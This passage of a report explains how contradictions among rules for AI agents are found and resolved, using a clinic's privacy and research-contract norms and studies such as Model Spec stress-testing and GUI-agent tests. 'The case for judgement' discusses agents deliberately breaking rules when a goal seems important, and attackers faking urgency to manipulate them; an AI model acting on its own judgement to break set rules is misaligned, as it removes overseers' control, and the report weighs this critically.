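Searches for real contradictions also produce many false alarms. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compares language models with two specialised programs, PolicyLint and PoliGraph, on ten companies' privacy policies. PolicyLint reported five contradictions, all in one policy, and none was real. PoliGraph, which filters PolicyLint's results, found no real ones either. The best combination of model and prompt found some, but only 26.3% of the contradictions it reported were real. Nobody had a complete list of the contradictions in these policies, so the share that each method missed is unknown.

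### Finding the pair in a police library

Baker and colleagues measured separately how well a system judges two sections and how well it finds them in the first place. Their benchmark has 302 pairs of real sections, of which 26 conflict. They built two systems:

- **Retrieve-Judge** computes an embedding for each section, finds the sections with the most similar embeddings, and has a language model judge those pairs.
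- **Screen-Confirm** first reduces one document to a list of single-sentence requirements. A cheap model compares this list with every section of another document, and a stronger model rechecks each suspected match.

The table gives the share of the conflicts that each system caught:

| System | Given the pair | Having to find the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-Judge | 73.1% | 41.8% (estimate) |
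| Screen-Confirm | 88.5% | 61.5% |

Similarity search works when conflicting rules share their wording. Two rules that set minimums of 20 and 16 hours were each other's closest match. But a rule that forbids narcotics officers to wear uniform off duty and a rule that requires uniform on extra-duty jobs were not among each other's 20 closest matches. Trying eight different judges made little difference, because judges assess only the pairs that the search returns.

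About 60% of the conflicts that Screen-Confirm reported were false alarms. Baker and colleagues accept this because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false report but never sees a missed conflict. They expect more false alarms in ordinary use, where conflicts are rarer than in the benchmark.

The results probably overstate the systems' performance for other reasons too. Language models proposed the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. Baker and colleagues also tuned the systems on the same 302 pairs they used for testing. The rules in every pair share some vocabulary, so the benchmark contains no conflict between rules with entirely different wording.

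The search is quick and cheap, however. Retrieve-Judge covered the department's library in five minutes for $13, and Screen-Confirm compared one procedure with two others in two and a half minutes for $1.60. Reviewers in the pilot mostly wanted the second kind of check, to compare a document they were revising with the few others it had to agree with.

### Stress-testing a behaviour document

Comparing sentences in pairs works badly for a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, whose principles are so general that most of them look compatible on paper. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for situations in which the principles conflict.

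They started from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. For each pair, language models wrote a user request that an assistant could not answer without favouring one value over the other. In one of these requests, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. In further versions of the requests, the user leaned towards one of the two values. This process produced more than 410,000 usable requests.

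Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which Zhang and colleagues used to score every answer. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

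Models trained on the same clear document should answer alike, so disagreement between them may point to an unclear or contradictory passage. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five answers failed for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

Reading such cases revealed several kinds of problem:

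- **Contradiction.** The Model Spec required models to assume good intentions and also to avoid providing dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, answering broke one principle and refusing broke the other.
- **Ambiguity.** It asked for an objective point of view, but models differed over what that meant for a company that charges different prices in richer and poorer regions.
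- **Gap.** When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, every model refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all the answers because nothing in the document ranked one above another.

Five failures are only indirect evidence that the document is contradictory, because they may also mean that training did not work or that the judges misread the rules. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. Agreement between the tested models can also hide a problem. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, a refusal that Zhang and colleagues considered contrary to the principle that no topic is off limits.

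OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, so these findings describe an older version. Running the same requests against the new text would show which problems remain.

### Comparing structured policies by topic

IBM's Granite.Trust tools work on partly structured policies. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format with two lists for each risk, one of things a model's reply may contain and one of things it cannot contain. The entries are in ordinary English, so a lawyer can write them.

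The conflict tool first estimates whether two policies concern the same topic. If they do, it reports a serious conflict wherever one allows what the other forbids. It also reports different response strategies, such as when one policy calls for an informative answer and the other for a refusal, and lists risks that only one policy covers. The format has no way to express general obligations, so the tool could represent the weak conflict between N1 and N3 but not the strong one between N1 and N2.

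Two of IBM's sample policies would likely cause a false alarm. One allows educational information about alcohol's effects on young people and is meant for places where adults may drink. The other forbids any information about alcoholic drinks and is meant for places where alcohol is illegal. The policies contradict each other, but no application should ever run under both. The place appears only in a free-text description, so a comparison by topic could easily miss it.

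Baracaldo and colleagues built the tool after watching five specialists search 102 draft policies for overlaps and conflicts and eventually reduce them to 80. The published evaluation covers how people used the format and the quality of the training data generated from it, but not the conflict tool's accuracy. IBM advises having experts verify the tool's output.

### Do agents stop at a contradiction?

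If a search misses a conflict, the agent might still notice it and stop. Huang, Ju and colleagues tested this in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) with agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. They altered ordinary instructions so that some contradicted themselves, such as one to save a file by clicking the delete button. Others did not match the screen, such as one to click a red button when all the buttons were blue. The agent succeeded only if it stopped and reported failure.

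The table shows success rates for four of the ten models. The checking prompt told the agent to verify that the instruction made sense before acting:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Self-contradictory instructions | Self-contradictory, with checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 47.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% | 0.9% | 2.2% |

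Some agents mentioned the contradiction in their reasoning and clicked anyway. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which detects signs of a contradiction in the model's internal activity and pushes that activity towards stopping. With both measures, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped for 84.2% of the self-contradictory instructions, and its score on ordinary ones fell by only one point. The second measure requires access to the model's internals, so a clinic that rents a closed model could use only the prompt.

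Most of the test concerned a single step. A small trial used 50 longer tasks in which the contradiction appeared only after several steps. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped in 2% of these tasks without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with both measures. Newer models may do better, but the clinic should not rely on its research agent to notice in June that N1 and N2 conflict.

### Text search and formal checking compared

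| | Text search | Formal checking |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conflicts | Rules it did not extract, pairs it did not compare, wrong judgements | Norms or facts that nobody formalised |
| False alarms | Common | Fewer, mostly from wrong translations or impossible situations |
| Explanation | A model's summary, which may be wrong | The norms that cannot hold together, often with an example |
| Repeatability | Can change with the model, the prompt or an unrelated edit | Same verdict for the same norms and facts |

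One clear advantage of text search is that a language model can use facts nobody has recorded. Given N1 and N2 in plain English, it may well infer that a trial dataset contains health records, while a formal checker needs that fact in its ontology. But a search that compares sections two at a time would miss the conflict among N6, N7 and N8, just as the pairwise formal checkers do.

Poor repeatability makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. When someone edits a document, Retrieve-Judge may retrieve different neighbours for its sections. A pair can disappear from the report before anyone has confirmed the repair, and other pairs can appear for the first time. Baker and colleagues recommend Screen-Confirm for rechecking because it goes through every section each time.

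### Using both

The clinic could let text search propose candidates and a solver test those that can be formalised:

1. **Search broadly.** Compare each new or revised document with every document that concerns the same acts or records, section by section. Similarity search can cover the rest of the handbook.
2. **Ask for a situation.** For each suspected conflict, have the language model quote both rules and describe a case in which an agent could not obey them together. A program should check that the quotations really occur in the documents.
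3. **Formalise the candidates.** Translate both rules and the facts they depend on, and have a person compare the translation with the source sentences.
4. **Run the solver.** If the norms cannot hold together, the conflict is confirmed for that translation. If they can, the solver returns a way to comply with both.
5. **Send the rest to a person.** Rules that have to stay in prose go to someone who knows the work, together with the model's example.

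For N1 and N2, the fourth step would confirm the conflict. For the police rules with minimums of 20 and 16 hours, the solver would find that 20 hours satisfies both. Somebody should still correct the rules, because an officer who reads only the second may stop at 16 hours. The reviewer's form therefore needs a category for rules that are compatible but misleading. Permissions need the separate test for weak conflicts, because a solver that looks only for a way to comply would find no conflict between N1 and N3.

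The solver removes false alarms but cannot recover conflicts that the search missed. The clinic should therefore formalise all its norms about irreversible acts, such as sending health records outside the clinic, whether or not the search has flagged them. To test the search on the rest of the handbook, it can plant a few conflicts in a copy and count how many the search finds. Someone who hasn't seen the original rules should write the planted conflicts, so that they don't repeat the handbook's wording.

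## Resolving the conflicts found

A checker can show in May that N1 and N2 conflict, but someone still has to decide what to do about it before the research agent's duty begins on 1 June.

### Six kinds of repair

The clinic can change one of the norms, decide which of them prevails, change the situation they apply to, or hand the case to a person:

| Repair | Applied to N1 and N2 | Who can make it |
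|---|---|---|
| Delete a norm | Drop N2 and keep the dataset in the clinic | Management, with the university's consent, because N2 comes from a contract |
| Narrow a norm | Limit N1 so that it no longer covers this dataset, this recipient and these 30 days | The privacy officer |
| Add an exception | Let N1 give way whenever the privacy officer has approved a research contract | The privacy officer |
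| Rank the norms | Leave both as they are and record that N2 prevails | Someone with authority over both, such as the clinic's director |
| Change the facts | Replace the patients' records in the dataset with totals for each treatment group | The research team, if the university accepts the totals |
| Send the case to a person | Have the agent ask before it sends the dataset | Whoever the director appoints to answer |

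Deleting N1 would also end the conflict, but every other patient's records would lose their protection. Narrowing a norm removes a fixed set of cases from it, while a similar method, adding an exception, removes any case that meets a stated condition. The exception in the table would therefore also cover next year's research contract. This saves work, but the privacy officer has to read every contract with the exception in mind.

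If N1 restates a privacy law, nobody at the clinic has the authority to delete it, narrow it or rank another norm above it. The privacy officer could at most add to N1 an exception that the law already contains.

The head of research, who wants N2 fulfilled, should not be able to make the repair alone. This is hard to enforce when several departments can edit the same set of rules. Joshi and colleagues see a need for a protocol that lets a lower authority add to a higher one's rules without overriding them, but regard its design as an open problem.

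### Authority, date and specificity

Lawyers have three old principles for deciding which of two norms prevails. Designers of multi-agent systems commonly use the same three, according to Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*:

- **Higher authority** (*lex superior*): the norm from the more powerful issuer prevails.
- **Later date** (*lex posterior*): the newer norm prevails.
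- **Greater specificity** (*lex specialis*): the norm about the narrower case prevails.

Conflicting norms can be ranked by who issued them, when they were issued, or how specific they are, but often only one of these criteria is useful. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) repeats an example by the logician John Horty, in which one rule forbids eating with the fingers and another requires eating asparagus with them. Nobody knows who issued these rules or when, but the second is clearly more specific.

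At the clinic, the principles can disagree. Suppose the board issues N1 in March, and the head of research signs the contract behind N2 in April. N1 has the higher authority, but N2 is later and more specific. In a second version of the story, the board approves both norms, N2 in March and N1 in April:

| | Authority | Date | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board issues N1 in March, head of research signs N2 in April | N1 | N2 | N2 |
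| Board issues N2 in March and N1 in April | Tie | N1 | N2 |

A program that applies all three principles must rank them. Choosing whichever norm most of the principles favor would be a bad substitute, because in the first case the head of research would overrule the board just by writing a later and more detailed norm. If the program ranks authority first, then specificity, then date, N1 prevails in the first case and N2 in the second. Lawyers often put specificity before date because someone who issues a general rule rarely means to abolish every earlier special arrangement.

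Even with an order, some conflicts remain unresolved. If one norm forbids sending health records outside and another requires sending all invoices to an insurer, neither is more specific, because only some invoices contain health records. If the same person also issued both norms on the same day, none of the principles helps, and a person has to decide.

### Narrowing one of the norms

Vasconcelos and colleagues resolve a conflict by cutting the overlap out of one norm's range. In their sensor example, an agent must deploy a sensor in an area that partly coincides with a forbidden area. They cut the prohibition, but a program could equally cut the obligation. Counted in whole-number positions, the results differ a good deal:

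| Norm narrowed | Positions the obligation covers | Positions the prohibition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,681 | 1,456 |
| Prohibition | 1,681 | 390 |
| Obligation | 615 | 1,456 |

Narrowing the prohibition removes protection from nearly three quarters of the protected area. Narrowing the obligation sacrifices much less if one sensor anywhere in the area is enough, but not if the obligation's author needs one at every position.

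When two norms overlap in time, sometimes it makes sense to shorten one but not the other. In an example from Joyce, an agent should work from 9:00 to 17:00 and take a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:00. The overlap should be cut from the working hours, leaving two working periods with a break between them, because cutting it from the lunch break would remove the break entirely.

Everything N2 requires falls within what N1 forbids, so narrowing N2 to remove the conflict would leave the research agent with no duty and the university without the dataset. Narrowing N1 only creates an exception for one agent, one file, one recipient and 30 days. When one norm lies wholly inside another, narrowing the wider one keeps both in force and gives the same result as the principle of specificity.

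The conflict between N4 and N5 can be resolved by narrowing either norm. Narrowing N5 would let agents write audit entries during the backup, which might damage the backup. Narrowing N4 would postpone any entry due during the backup until 23:01, so an auditor might have to wait an hour to learn of a transfer. For most clinics, the delay would probably do less harm than a damaged backup.

Narrowed norms are awkward to maintain. If the clinic cancels the trial on 10 June, N2 no longer requires anything, but the exception in N1 remains until the end of the month. Olson and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that rewrite norms, because someone has to track a long chain of edits and what each one depends on. The privacy officer can avoid the problem here by referring to N2 in N1, for example with "except for the transfer that N2 requires". The exception then ends when N2 ends.

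### Precedence in XACML, Cedar and Rei

Once the clinic has decided which norm prevails, the enforcement software has to apply the decision. In XACML, the policy author chooses a combining algorithm for each set of policies. Under "deny-overrides", a single refusal blocks an act, while under "permit-overrides" a single permission allows it. Under "first-applicable", the first rule in the list that matches the request decides. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so there is no such setting.

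Rei expresses precedence as a statement about two named rules. This one makes N3 prevail over N1:

```
clinic:N3OverN1 a metapolicy:RulePriority ;
    metapolicy:greaterPriority clinic:N3 ;
    metapolicy:lesserPriority  clinic:N1 .
```

Such a statement is a metapolicy, a rule about rules. Suppose the research agent asks to send a de-identified record to an outside laboratory. N1 forbids this and N3 permits it, so the answer depends on the mechanism:

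| Mechanism | Answer |
|---|---|
| XACML, deny-overrides | Refuse |
| XACML, permit-overrides | Allow |
| XACML, first-applicable | Refuse if N1 comes first in the list, allow if N3 does |
| Cedar, with N1 and N3 as separate policies | Refuse |
| Rei, with the priority above | Allow |

Two of these mechanisms allow the request, but they affect other requests differently. Joshi and colleagues point out that a combining algorithm covers a whole set of policies. If the set also contains a permission for the booking agent to email patients' relatives, "permit-overrides" makes this permission override N1 too, and the agent may then email test results. Rei's statement affects only N1 and N3. An XACML author can get a similar result by putting N1 and N3 in a separate, smaller set, but has to remember why that set exists.

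### What default denial can settle

Default denial means refusing any act that no rule permits. The clinic can extend it to conflicts by refusing an act while two norms conflict over it. This settles the weak conflict between N1 and N3, because the research agent can leave its permission unused without breaking a norm.

The same policy does not resolve the conflict between N1 and N2, because an agent forbidden to send the trial dataset breaks N2 at the end of June. Each mechanism in the table can only allow or refuse an act, and neither decision complies with both norms.

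For N1 to prevail properly, someone must also release the agent from N2. Rei can express this with a dispensation and a second priority statement that ranks the dispensation above N2, as in the banking example from Joshi and colleagues. The research agent would then have no unfulfilled duty in the clinic's system, but the clinic would still owe the university a dataset.

### A calculus in which the later norm wins

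The calculus by Olson and colleagues keeps every norm as its author stated it and determines which conclusions still hold. It is meant for an agent that has to keep up with another person's changing wishes, such as those of a sister who is cooking. Like defeasible deontic logic, it allows other statements to defeat a conclusion, but it uses the dates of the statements instead of a ranking supplied by the author.

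The conclusions spread from one act to another in two directions. An obligation spreads to more general acts, so someone who must help cook vegetables must also cook. A prohibition spreads to more specific acts, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables either. Each inference holds unless a later statement on the same line of acts contradicts it. There are three kinds of statement, since an act can be obligatory, forbidden or optional. Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about pairs of them, and these three cases matter most here:

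| Statements | Result |
|---|---|
| "Do not cook vegetables", then "You must help cook vegetables" | She wants help with the vegetables, and other ways of cooking them stay forbidden |
| "You must help cook vegetables", then "Do not cook vegetables" | The duty disappears, and all cooking of vegetables is forbidden |
| "You must cook" and "Do not cook vegetables", in either order | Both hold, because one can cook something else |

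Olson and colleagues conclude that specificity is a "red herring". In the third case, the more specific norm seems to win regardless of the order, but only because the two norms never conflicted. In the first two cases, the norms do conflict, and the date determines which one prevails.

N1 and N2 fit the first two rows. If the clinic adopted N1 in March and N2 in April, N2 becomes an exception to N1, and all other transfers of health records stay forbidden. But if the privacy officer reissues N1 in May to correct a spelling mistake, N1 becomes the later norm, and the calculus cancels the duty to send the dataset. That result is reasonable for a sister who has changed her mind, but not for a clinic where the privacy officer has never heard of the contract. The case shows that specificity matters after all when several people write the norms. Olson and colleagues leave norms from several sources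 to future work.

The third row also has a gap. The calculus assumes that an agent can fulfil a general duty in some way that is still allowed. If an agent must send the dataset but may not use the portal or couriers, the calculus would keep all three norms in force and report no conflict, even if there were no other way to send it.

Olson and colleagues offer only proofs as evidence. They were still building the calculus into a working system when they published it, so they report no experiments with people's actual instructions.

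### Choosing norms by colouring a graph

Joyce's method, from a master's dissertation that went online in January 2025, resolves many conflicts at once. It uses argumentation, a branch of logic in which arguments attack one another and a program looks for a set that can be accepted together. Joyce treats norms as the arguments, and two norms attack each other if they conflict. In one example, which resembles N1 and N2, an employee called Andy must not disclose confidential information to other companies but must share information about a joint project with one of them.

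The program builds a graph with a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict. It then colours the points so that no two conflicting norms share a colour. Finally, it scores each colour, keeps the norms with the highest-scoring colour and drops the rest. The score can be the number of norms with that colour, or the number of conflicts in which they take precedence by authority, date or specificity.

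The clinic's graph has three lines: N1–N2, N1–N3 and N4–N5. Two colours are enough. Suppose that N1 has higher authority than N2 and N3, and that N4 has higher authority than N5. One possible colouring gives these scores:

| Colour | Norms | Number of norms | Conflicts won by authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | N1, N5 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | N2, N3, N4 | 3 | 1 |

If the program keeps as many norms as possible, it chooses blue and drops the privacy rule. If it goes by authority, it chooses red and keeps N1. But it then drops N4 and keeps N5, which has lower authority, only because N5 has the same colour as N1. The two conflicts are unrelated, and a different colouring would have kept N4. A clinic that uses this method should therefore run it separately on each connected part of the graph.

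A refined version narrows norms instead of dropping them. It goes through the colours from best to worst and removes the part of each norm that conflicts with the norms already kept. If red came first, N4 would still apply outside the backup hour, but nothing would remain of N2 and N3. All versions miss conflicts such as the one among N6, N7 and N8, because each line joins only two norms.

Joyce proves that the set of norms the basic version keeps is free of conflicts. Joyce also tests the method on random graphs of 16 norms, running ten trials for each number of conflicts. The method kept more norms than a procedure that drops conflicting norms at random. When the score was the number of norms, it kept about as many as a search for the largest set without conflicts. When the score was based on a ranking, adding back every norm that conflicted with nothing in the chosen set raised the number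 of norms kept. In a second test, with 250 trials for each number of conflicts, adding these norms back did not raise the score for importance. Joyce does not test the versions that narrow norms.

These tests use random graphs, which contain no privacy rules, so they show how many norms the method keeps but not whether an organisation could do without the rest. The formula for the later-date principle, as printed, gives points to the earlier norm, so anyone implementing the method should check it.

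### Settling conflicts in advance

Both methods resolve conflicts without asking anyone. Besanson is stricter in SARC, a design that places checks before, during and after each of an agent's actions. Either the specification must resolve a conflict between rules before the agents run, or a person must decide it. Agents may not negotiate an answer in ordinary language while they work, because nobody could audit the result afterwards.

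SARC blocks an action if any hard constraint forbids it, and sends the case to a person if this leaves the agent unable to proceed. In those cases, it ranks the rules by source, with regulation first, contracts second and operational rules last. The clinic could use the same order for N1 and N2, but would have to find out where N1 comes from. If N1 restates a law, it prevails over the research contract, but if it is only a house rule, the contract prevails.

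Sending cases to a person works only if the person has time to answer. In one of Besanson's examples, a manager has 600 seconds to approve a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody responds. Besanson treats the reviewers as a queue, in which waiting times rise steeply as the reviewers become busier. By the standard formula for such a queue, if one reviewer needs an average of ten minutes per case, the average wait is about 10 minutes when three cases arrive per hour and about 50 minutes when five do.

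Refusing to act when nobody answers is safe for prohibitions but not for obligations. If the research agent first asks about N2 on the evening of 30 June and nobody answers, the contract is broken, so it should ask on 1 June. For N4, which has a limit of 60 seconds, the agent has to ask before it sends the file.

Besanson's simulated purchasing task contains no conflicting rules, so it does not test this way of handling conflicts, which is supported only by argument.

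### The case for judgement

Suppose an emergency doctor at another hospital asks one of the clinic's agents at three in the morning which drugs an unconscious patient is allergic to. One norm requires agents to answer urgent questions about a patient's safety, and N1 forbids sending the answer. Nobody foresaw the case and the officer on call is asleep, so the time limit passes and the system refuses. A receptionist in the same position would probably read out the allergies, and most people would approve.

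Such cases will keep arising, since designers cannot foresee every exceptional situation. Refusing also has consequences, and here it could kill the patient. An agent that understands what N1 is for could see that the patient would want the doctor to know. Some researchers already allow agents this kind of freedom. Joshi and colleagues mention AOPL-P, an extension of AOPL in which an agent can weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the value of its goal, and deliberately break the rule when the goal matters enough.

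But anyone can claim to be an emergency doctor. An attacker who knows that urgency overrides N1 will write urgent emails, and a language model may treat them as genuine. The model may also decide the same case differently from one night to the next. The clinic could log the model's reasons, but an auditor would have no rule to compare them with. An agent also has to recognise a conflict before it can judge it, and in tests by Huang and colleagues, many agents carried out contradictory instructions without stopping.

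The choice should depend on whether someone can undo the act. If two norms conflict over which patient gets an available appointment, a language model can settle the conflict and report its decision, because staff can change the booking in the morning. Nobody can take back a health record once it has left the clinic, so Besanson's rule is better for N1.

The clinic can still provide for emergencies it cannot describe in detail. It could permit agents to send only a patient's allergies and current medicines, and only to emergency departments on a verified list of addresses. It could also oblige the agents to alert the officer on call at once. The model would have to judge whether a request is urgent, but a program could check the recipient and the contents. If the model judged wrongly, a hospital would receive only a little information.

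### Repairing, rechecking and recording

Suppose the privacy officer adds the exception for N2. The new N1 reads: "No agent may send health records outside the clinic, except for the transfer that N2 requires." The clinic then has to run every check again, including those for sequences of actions and for three or more norms. According to Santos and colleagues, designers who use ROMAS also change the model after a conflict and rerun the detection.

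Repairing one norm can make other conflicts more pressing. Before N1 had an exception, an agent that obeyed it never sent the trial dataset. Now the research agent has to send it, and if it does so at 22:15, the conflict between N4 and N5 applies. If the handbook also contains N6, N7 and N8, the agent still has no permitted way to send the dataset until someone repairs one of them too.

Passing the checks is not enough, because a handbook that forbids everything and requires nothing has no conflicts either. The clinic also needs a list of cases with the answers it wants, which the authors of both norms should agree on before anyone edits the text:

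| Case | Wanted answer |
|---|---|
| The research agent sends the trial dataset to the partner university on 10 June | Allow |
| The research agent sends it there on 1 July | Refuse |
| The research agent sends it to another university | Refuse |
| The booking agent sends it to the partner university | Refuse |
| The research agent sends one patient's full file to the partner university | Refuse |

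The first case tests whether the repair restored the behaviour N2 requires, and the others test whether N1 still protects everything else. The clinic should keep the list of cases and rerun them after every later change.

Finally, somebody has to record the reason. Besanson recommends that every rule have an owner, a record of its approval, a date from which it applies and a history of changes. Joshi and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise in financial firms, where staff relax an agent's limits a little at a time until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. For N1, the entry could look like this:

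```
change:      N1 excludes the transfer that N2 requires
conflict:    N1 with N2, 1 to 30 June 2027
reason:      the contract requires the transfer, and the
             university has accepted the clinic's privacy terms
decided by:  privacy officer, 24 May 2027
rejected:    totals instead of records (university declined)
depends on:  N2
review:      1 July 2027
```

The line "depends on" matters because editing N2 now also changes what N1 forbids. If the head of research added a second dataset to N2, the exception would cover that dataset too. The privacy officer therefore now has to approve changes to N2, and each change is a reason to rerun the checks and the list of cases.
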